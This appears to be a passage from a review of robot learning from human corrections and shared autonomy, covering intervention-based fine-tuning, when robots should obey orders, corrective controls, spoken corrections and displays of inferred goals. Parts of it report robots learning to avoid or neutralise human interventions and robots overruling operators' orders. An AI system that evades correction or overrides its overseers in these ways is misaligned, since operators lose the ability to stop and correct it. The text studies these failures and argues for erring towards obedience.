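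Their remedy, *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning* (RIFT), starts from a *prior policy*, a controller the robot had before supervision began, perhaps trained by imitating demonstrations. RIFT penalises the robot for interventions and, much more lightly, for departing from the prior policy. The robot therefore learns to avoid behaviour that prompts interventions and otherwise to stay close to the prior policy. For example, a lander whose prior policy tried to land will keep trying to land.

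The researchers compared the two methods on the lander with simulated supervisors of varying quality:

| Supervisor | Successful landings with RLIF | Successful landings with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| intervenes at once | 62% | 99% |
| intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| misses 99% of the moments that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| needlessly stops 95% of attempts | 38% | 85% |
| needlessly stops 99% of attempts | 59% | 61% |

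Missed interventions do little harm to RIFT because they only weaken the penalty. Needless stops are worse because each one ends an attempt early, so the robot never learns what would have happened next.

If the training program treats a stop as the true end of the attempt, the robot loses all the rewards that might have followed, so it learns to avoid stops even when they carry no penalty. In a test that treated stops this way, the success rate collapsed. RIFT instead treats a stop as a break in the recording and continues to estimate the value of what would have come next.

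RIFT depends on a prior policy that contains some knowledge of the task. To confirm this, the researchers built a prior policy that had learned only from interventions. It landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. RIFT also doesn't protect against dangers the supervisor overlooks. When the simulated supervisor watched only the craft's horizontal movement, some of the RIFT landers crashed into the ground.

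All the supervisors were computer programs, and human ones might have prevented the hovering. The eight people in *Q-OIL* stepped in when a robot stopped making progress, so they would probably have intervened with a craft that hovered without landing. The emergency-stop rule didn't cover stalling. A designer could make the face smaller without changing the learning method by telling supervisors to step in when the robot stalls.

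This failure mainly affects robots that learn from occasional corrections, because an operator who steers all the time gives the robot no periods without input to seek out. This is an inference, since the researchers studied only emergency stops. A designer could cause the same problem under continuous control by training a robot to reduce joystick use. The robot might then learn to make steering pointless, so that people stop trying.

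### When the robot overrules the operator

A robot that infers what someone wants will sometimes conclude that their latest instruction is a mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask when the robot should then disobey it. They observe that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

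In their model, the person orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same thing, but only the person knows the weights θ on the features, and the person makes noisily rational errors. Milli and colleagues call this a *supervision POMDP*. For most of the analysis, they simplify it so that each round is independent of the last. They then measure the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows the order, and its *autonomy advantage*:

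Δ = average of (reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action)

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. If a robot's model of the person is correct, inferring the weights and picking the action with the highest expected reward can't do worse than this on average, because obeying is always one of its options. It does strictly better unless the person never makes mistakes. As the robot learns the weights, it comes to follow only the orders that are best. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

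Suppose an operator has pushed left, towards the cup, four times, then notices that the cup is cracked and pushes right. The odds on the cup are still 4³, or 64 to one, so the robot's belief that the operator wants the cup is 0.98. The robot has no feature for cracks, and its model assumes that people never change their goal. Under that model, the last push was almost certainly a slip, and the robot should continue towards the cup.

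In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed more often than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than robots with the right features. They still did better than a robot that simply obeyed, and in time they gained as much as a robot with the right features. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

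A robot with too few features disobeys some orders because it can't represent them. Suppose its only feature is the height of a mug, with a single weight that is either positive or negative. It can represent an order to carry the mug as high or as low as possible. But no weight makes the middle height the best choice, so the robot will never obey an order to carry the mug there.

Misjudging how often a person errs affects some robots more than others. Milli and colleagues consider a robot that has no prior and uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable. If it misjudges the person's reliability, its estimated weights are all scaled by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. A fully Bayesian robot, which balances the orders against its prior, does best when its model is right. But if it thinks the person more error-prone than they are, it relies too little on their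 orders and may choose a different action.

The simpler robot can also check for missing features. When it has received only one order, it obeys if some set of weights would make that order the best choice. It can therefore obey every order during a trial period and check whether it would have followed each one if it had received only that order. If it often would not have, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

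Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. The case for deferring to the operator is stronger than their model implies, because the model's reward depends only on the action the robot takes and gives no value to the person being in control. People do value control, which may be why participants in the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues tended to prefer blending, the slower method. If control matters to someone, it is a feature missing from the robot's model of what they want, and the robot ignores it when it overrules them.

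If a robot carries out a mistaken order, the operator can usually see the result and give a better one, but a robot that wrongly ignores an order may ignore the next one too, because it will judge it with the same faulty model. Correction comes too late, however, when a mistaken order does damage at once, as with the child in the car. A sensible compromise would be to let the robot question orders that start something dangerous, but never orders to stop or back away.

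A correction that fits none of the robot's objectives is a sign that a feature is missing, and Milli and colleagues found that obedience is most valuable in that case. This conflicts with a suggestion by Bobu and colleagues that an assistive robot working close to a person might dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. A robot can avoid the conflict by treating movement and learning separately. It can give way to an unexplained push, and stay away from the place it was pushed from, without changing its beliefs about what the person wants.

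The robot probably overrules operators who steer continuously more often than those who make occasional corrections, but each overruled correction is potentially a greater loss. This is an inference, because in the model of Milli and colleagues the person gives an order at every step. When someone steers, their many earlier inputs can easily outweigh a single new one. A correction is rare and takes effort, so it is less likely to be a slip, and it may be the person's only way to tell the robot that something is wrong.

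## How should controls and displays be designed?

A robot that learns only from a push must infer which of several changes the person meant, and it may be unable to represent the right one. Designers can make this inference easier with controls that limit what a person can change and displays that show the person what the robot has inferred. Both also change how people behave, so the robot's observation model must account for them.

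### Controls that adjust only some variables

Hagenow, Senft and colleagues describe one approach in *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability* (2021). An arm does a job by itself while the operator adjusts a few chosen variables. The robot's command is

x = x_n + δy

Here x_n is the command from the robot's own plan and δy is the operator's correction. The command can include any quantity the robot controls, such as position, pressing force or speed, but the operator can change only the variables the designer selected. During sanding, for example, an operator might add 5 newtons to the planned force without changing the path. *Corrective shared autonomy* adds the two commands rather than averaging them as blending does, so the robot follows its full plan whenever the operator gives no input.

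Each correction builds up smoothly while the operator holds the control and fades after they let go. Operators can also push against the direction of travel to slow the robot or run its motion backwards. Reversing lets them go back over a missed spot, which is useful because people often notice a fault only after the tool has passed.

Six people tried the method on three tasks modelled on aircraft manufacturing. The researchers built errors into the robot's plan for each one. Two of three rivets were 3 millimetres out of line, the polishing force was too low for a marked patch, and one of ten passes with a roller would crease the material. Participants also did each task by hand, and by steering the tool's position while the robot controlled its angle. The table gives the average time they spent giving input, out of the total time:

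| Task | By hand | Steering | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting rivets | 7.9 of 8.5 s | 34.9 of 64.0 s | 9.8 of 44.3 s |
| Polishing | 7.7 of 7.7 s | 21.5 of 24.1 s | 6.3 of 12.3 s |
| Rolling on a covering | 45.9 of 47.2 s | 46.5 of 82.7 s | 14.7 of 118.6 s |

Correcting took much less of people's time than steering. In the rolling task, people making corrections were active for only 12% of the run, which would leave time for other work. But that run was also the slowest of the three. Hagenow and colleagues' figures show that correcting took longer overall than steering in this task, although they write that total time tended to be lower with correcting on every task. They had slowed the robot so that people could spot problems in time. The study had six participants and no statistical tests. Everyone also practised first, so people may have known where to expect the errors.

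In *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations* (2021), Hagenow, Senft and colleagues use expert demonstrations to choose which variables the operator can correct. They assume that whatever an expert varies from one run to the next is probably what an operator will need to adjust.

The method lines up the recordings in time and applies *principal component analysis* at each moment, a standard technique that finds the direction in which the data vary most. Suppose an expert pressed on one spot with 10, 15 and 20 newtons in three runs, and set the tool's motor to 2, 3 and 4 volts. The three points lie on a line, so a single knob can cover all the variation, adding 1 volt for every 5 newtons. The knob's normal range extends to three standard deviations of the expert's behaviour, where it meets a stiff virtual wall. If the operator pushes into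 the wall, the correction keeps growing while they push, so they can still exceed anything in the demonstrations.

Nine people used the system to clean marker and paint off a replica of an aircraft fuselage. In one task, a single combination of more force, a faster tool and slower travel explained 86% of the variation between demonstrations, so participants adjusted the robot with a single knob. They removed about 90% of the colour, compared with 77% when the robot worked alone. The other task also required them to adjust how close the tool came to a raised strip, so they used a device that moves in three directions. They removed 96%, compared with 57% for the robot alone. However, every participant also reversed the robot for at least one extra pass, so some of the improvement may come from repetition. The study also didn't compare the learned controls with ones a designer had chosen.

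### What a narrow control can and cannot express

Limiting the controls makes a correction easier to interpret. When the person in the earlier example pressed down on an arm carrying a mug, the mug also moved slightly away from them, and the robot had to decide whether they meant both changes. A lever that changes only the height would have kept the distance the same, so the robot wouldn't have needed a separate rule for guessing which feature the person meant to change.

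A person who has only a height lever can't use it to ask for the mug to be further away, so the robot should learn nothing about distance from the lack of a correction. In an intervention model, correcting the distance is impossible, so satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to make no correction. If the robot treated the lack of a correction as approval, it would become confident in a preference that nobody had expressed.

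People may also use the control they have in place of the one they need. Someone who finds the mug too close but can't adjust its distance might raise it instead, and the robot would wrongly learn that they like it high. The two studies of corrective shared autonomy could not reveal such errors, because the robots carried out corrections without learning from them. A designer who adds learning should record which variables the person could adjust at each moment and have the robot infer preferences only about those.

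Controls chosen from demonstrations have a similar gap. If an obstacle appears in the path that wasn't in any demonstration, the person may be unable to steer around it with the knob. The virtual wall doesn't help, because pushing into it only produces a larger correction of the same kind.

The better the robot's plan, the fewer variables the operator needs to control. *A System for Human-Robot Teaming through End-User Programming and Shared Autonomy* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2024) describes a sanding robot built for two kinds of work. For parts with a known shape and a prepared plan, the operator had one control that combined force, speed and tool angle. For one-off repairs, where the operator had only marked out an area on a phone screen, they used a gamepad to control all the main variables separately.

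In informal trials, even with a well-tuned plan, the operator had to correct the robot for most of the run to keep it from sanding some areas too much and others too little. An operator who corrects this often is close to steering continuously. Technologists at an aircraft factory objected that the system took up too much of the worker's time, since workers can leave existing sanding robots to run while they do something else.

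### Corrections in words

A spoken correction can ask for a change that has no lever. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) combine speech with a two-axis joystick. The robot's motion has six components, three for position and three for rotation, and it depends on the joystick as follows:

a = B · z

Here z is the pair of numbers from the joystick and a is the motion. B is a 6 × 2 table of numbers that a neural network computes from the latest sentence and, where relevant, the positions of the objects. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick down brings the gripper to the book. If the book reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the operator can say "tilt down a little bit", and the stick will then tilt the gripper. The operator chooses the kind of motion with words and uses the stick to set the amount, which is hard to express in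 words. A robot that also inferred goals from the joystick would need a different observation model after each sentence, because the same push would produce a different motion.

The system needs little training data because a language model first classifies each sentence by whether its meaning depends on the scene. "Towards the blue marker" depends on where the marker is, but "to the left" means the same thing wherever the objects are, so the robot can learn it from a single example.

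Twelve university students used the system for tasks such as opening a drawer and watering a plant. Success rates for grasping objects, moving them and completing the whole task were significantly higher than with a version that accepted only the initial instruction, or with a robot that worked alone (p < 0.05). The robot that worked alone was a weak baseline because it had learned all five tasks from the same small set of demonstrations.

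Some participants did most of the task through corrections, moving the gripper along one axis at a time, the tedious kind of control the system was supposed to replace. "Rotate" and "tilt" were ambiguous because people sometimes used them from their own point of view and sometimes from the robot's. The system interpreted each sentence separately, so it couldn't act on "no, the other way" or "undo that".

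In newer systems, a person can speak to change the path of a robot that is moving by itself. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports an average delay of 1.7 seconds between the end of a sentence and the robot's response, including 1.3 seconds for the language model. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second covers 17 centimetres in that time, plus the distance it covers while the person is speaking. This delay is short enough for stating preferences about the rest of the motion, but a person who sees a collision coming still needs to be able to press a stop button or put a hand on the arm.

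Typed corrections may also help with features missing from the robot's list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method that uses typed remarks to change both the robot's internal representation of the task and its reward. In a user study, people corrected the robot until its behaviour matched a preference set by the experimenters, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The robot updated its reward after every remark, so participants could see the combined effect of all their remarks so far.

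A robot that accepts verbal corrections may still be unable to use them. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested whether vision-language-action models could benefit from advice such as "Lower the gripper further down before closing it" after a failed attempt in simulation. The advice helped less than letting the robot try again without it, and the timing of the advice did not explain the shortfall. If a robot ignores a spoken correction, the operator may wait for a change that never comes, and the robot may then wrongly treat the wait as approval. A short spoken or visual confirmation of what the robot is about to change would reduce this risk.

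### Why the robot should show what it has inferred

An operator who is steering can't see what the robot has inferred about their goal. If the robot has already identified the cup they want, further steering is wasted effort, but the operator has no reason to stop until they know this. A supervisor needs to know where the robot is going early enough to intervene before it makes a mistake.

The cup-and-bowl example shows how much a display could help a supervisor. Suppose the arm is heading for the bowl, but for the first three seconds its path would suit either object. With the rates assumed earlier, the chances that the operator steps in during those three seconds are:

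| The operator wants | Without a display | With a display |
|---|---|---|
| the cup | 27% | 66% |
| the bowl | 27% | 6% |

With the display, the operator is more likely to object when it is useful and less likely to object needlessly. The robot can also learn from silence, because the operator's chance of objecting now depends on which object they want. These figures use invented rates and assume that the operator looks at the display. The experiments below all involved people who were steering, so the benefit to supervisors is still a prediction.

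### Screens, speech and headsets

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues compared four ways of telling users which goal a robot had inferred. Twenty-five people used a game controller to steer a robot arm, which blended its own motion with their commands. One display drew a box around the object the robot had inferred they wanted. Another drew boxes around all the candidates and showed the robot's confidence in each. There were also two spoken versions. One named the inferred object whenever it changed, and the other read out the robot's confidence in each object that scored above 40%. Participants placed groceries on shelves and sorted recycling from a more cluttered table.

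In both tasks, all four forms of feedback significantly increased the share of time that the robot's inferred goal matched the person's actual goal. The four did not differ significantly from one another, although small differences could have gone undetected with 25 people. The inference method and the controller were the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from people steering differently. They could see or hear when the robot had inferred the wrong object and change their input.

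Belsare and colleagues also report fewer "corrective inputs" with feedback, but they use the term for switches in the robot's predicted goal, not actions by the person. The result shows that the prediction settled sooner, but it doesn't measure how often people stepped in to correct it.

People's preferences differed much more than their performance:

| Preferred version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
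| One box | 24% | 48% |
| Boxes and confidence for all objects | 52% | 16% |
| Spoken name | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken confidence levels | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |

People liked the extra detail when there were few objects, but not when the table was crowded. One participant said of the spoken confidence levels, "It was so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all!" A person can ignore a number on a screen more easily than a voice. Only the single box significantly increased trust, and only in the sorting task, where the average rating rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

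*Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, an earlier study, suggests that showing only the goal is sometimes not enough. Its 27 participants steered a robot arm to grasp objects while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which overlay computer images on the wearer's view. One group saw no added images, another saw a sphere around the inferred goal, and a third saw the sphere and virtual copies of the gripper along the planned path.

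Motion without input rose from 33% to 58%, as described earlier, only when people saw both the goal and the path. With the sphere alone it was 39%, not significantly different from 33%. People also rated the robot as more predictable with both images (3.15 out of 5) than with the sphere alone (2.26) or neither (2.22). The path may matter because an arm sometimes has to move away from an object before grasping it, and a person who sees only the right goal may think something has gone wrong.

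These results are compatible with those of Belsare and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Knowing the robot's goal is enough for a person to correct a wrong guess, but they may want to see the path before they give up control. The headset study was also small, and each person saw only one version, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the sphere.

### Showing the goal through motion

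A screen or headset takes attention away from the arm. Liu, Li and colleagues avoid this in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) by making the robot's assistance reveal the goal it has inferred. The robot compares how probable each possible motion would be if a person were steering towards the inferred goal g*, and if they were steering towards the most easily confused alternative:

L(a) = log P(a | x, g*) − log max P(a | x, g)

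The maximum runs over all the other goals. A motion that suits two goals equally well scores zero. The robot chooses the motion with the highest value of λ · L(a) + Q(a), where Q measures how close the motion brings the arm to the goal and λ sets how much clarity counts.

Suppose the cup lies 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the bowl 45 degrees to the right, both some way off, and the robot has inferred the cup. With β = 1, a motion aimed φ degrees to the outside of the cup makes progress of cos φ towards the cup and −sin φ towards the bowl, so its legibility is cos φ + sin φ. The robot therefore maximises

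λ · (cos φ + sin φ) + cos φ

The best angle satisfies tan φ = λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 0 the robot heads straight for the cup. With λ = 1 it aims about 27 degrees to the side of the cup, away from the bowl, and approaches the cup at 89% of full speed. With λ = 10 the angle is 42 degrees.

In a simulation with two goals close together, 20 people steered a dot with a game controller. The program paused halfway and asked whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred. With ordinary assistance (λ = 0), participants said the robot had understood them in 38% of trials and named the inferred goal correctly in 54%, barely better than guessing. Both figures rose to 96% with λ = 5 and 99% with λ = 10. Some participants found the strongest setting too assertive.

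Fifteen other people then used a real robot arm to reach one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10. It also increased the average time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds, because the robot took a less direct route.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident of the wrong goal. A clear motion towards the wrong box should be easier to notice, but their robot also takes a larger share of control as its confidence grows, so the person may have to push harder to stop it. If the person lets go, the robot takes over completely, which is convenient if they agree with it but risky if they have only paused to think. Their method also helps little when one object stands directly behind another, because moving to one side makes neither goal clearer.

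Legible motion might also help supervisors, though it did not make people step in sooner overall in the 2025 correction study by Wang and colleagues.

### Showing the goal through resistance

Chen, Xu and colleagues use the arm's response to the operator as a signal in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026). The arm moves readily when the operator steers the way the robot would go, and sluggishly when they steer another way. A number d sets the strength of the effect:

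d = d₁ ± d₂ · cos(angle between the operator's direction and the robot's)

The robot's confidence is the difference between the probabilities it assigns to the two most likely goals. When confidence is low, the sign is negative and d sets the damping, which slows the arm. When confidence is high, the sign is positive and d sets the stiffness, which determines how firmly the arm follows its command.

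The experiment used d₁ = 2. Suppose the switch comes at a confidence of 0.5. If the robot's belief is 0.625 in the cup and 0.375 in the bowl, its confidence is 0.25 and the formulas give d₂ = 1. At 10 centimetres a second, the arm meets a drag of 1 newton towards the cup and 3 newtons towards the bowl. If the belief in the cup rises to 0.875, the robot goes from hindering motion towards the bowl to helping motion towards the cup. The formulas again give d₂ = 1, but the extra stiffness is now 240 newtons per metre towards the cup and 80 towards the bowl.

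Under these formulas, the difference between directions is greatest just before the robot becomes confident enough to switch, disappears at the switch, and then grows again. At the switch, an operator may feel that the robot has lost track of the goal when it has actually become more confident about it.

Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used the system to grasp stationery. In some trials they kept one goal, and in others an audio prompt told them to switch goals once or twice. They were faster with it than with ordinary blending or direct control, and their commands were closer in direction to the robot's. Ordinary blending did not noticeably improve this agreement over direct control, and it made agreement worse when people switched back and forth between goals. Ten of the twelve preferred the new system. It worked with an ordinary game controller as well as with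 a haptic device, because people could see the arm speed up or slow down.

The study doesn't separate communication from physical help, since the same force signals the robot's intention and moves the arm. Closer agreement may also mean people gave in to the robot instead of understanding it. If motion towards the cup is easier, an undecided operator will tend to drift towards it, and the robot will count the drift as evidence that the operator wants the cup. An observation model for this system should treat a push against the resistance as stronger evidence than a push in the easier direction.

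### When the display changes the evidence

Every display has this kind of side effect, because people respond to what it shows. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues measured the response in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024). They displayed the robot's belief in each goal as a percentage to 25 people who controlled an animated robot online and 10 who used a real arm. In both groups, people gave significantly less input when they could see the percentages. A robot that expects steady steering would misinterpret these people, so the researchers changed its model of the operator. Each input u now has the cost

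C_g(x, u) = (distance to g after the input − distance before) + b(g) · ‖u‖

The last term is the effort of the input multiplied by the robot's displayed belief in the goal, b(g). Effort counts almost fully when the robot already has the right goal, because it is mostly wasted, and counts for little when the robot has the wrong goal and the effort is worthwhile. Without a display, the person can't tell which case applies, so the model replaces b(g) with 1.

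Suppose the display gives the cup 90% and the bowl 10%. The operator can push one unit left, push one unit right or do nothing, and β is 1. The noisily rational model then gives these probabilities:

| Input | If they want the cup | If they want the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Push left | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Nothing | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Push right | 0.07 | 0.65 |

With the display, doing nothing raises the robot's belief that the person wants the cup from 0.90 to 0.94, and a push to the right lowers it to 0.48. Without the display, doing nothing has a probability of 0.47 under either goal, so the belief stays at 0.90, and a push to the right lowers it only to 0.55. The display therefore makes both doing nothing and pushing more informative. It also makes steering more like supervision, because doing nothing now counts as evidence for the goal the robot is pursuing.

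Hoegerman and colleagues' update rule doesn't capture all of this. To save computation, it leaves out the division that makes the probabilities for each goal add up to one. Doing nothing then has a penalty of zero for every goal, so it leaves the belief unchanged. Their robot instead responds to silence by gradually taking a larger share of control.

Twelve people tested the complete system on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt shaker. They gave significantly fewer inputs than with hindsight optimization, which was tested with and without a display. The new system changed both the model of the operator and the rule for sharing control, so the study can't show which change reduced the input. Belsare and colleagues found that displays improved agreement even though the robot's inference stayed the same, so a display can help without a new observation model. Such a model matters most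 when the robot treats a lack of input as evidence.

Designers should fit the observation model to data from people who used the same display. They should also allow for operators who let go of the controls because the displayed goal is acceptable, even if it wasn't their first choice. A display doesn't make silence informative if the operator isn't looking at it, so a robot with an eye tracker could check that the operator has looked at the displayed goal before counting their silence as agreement.
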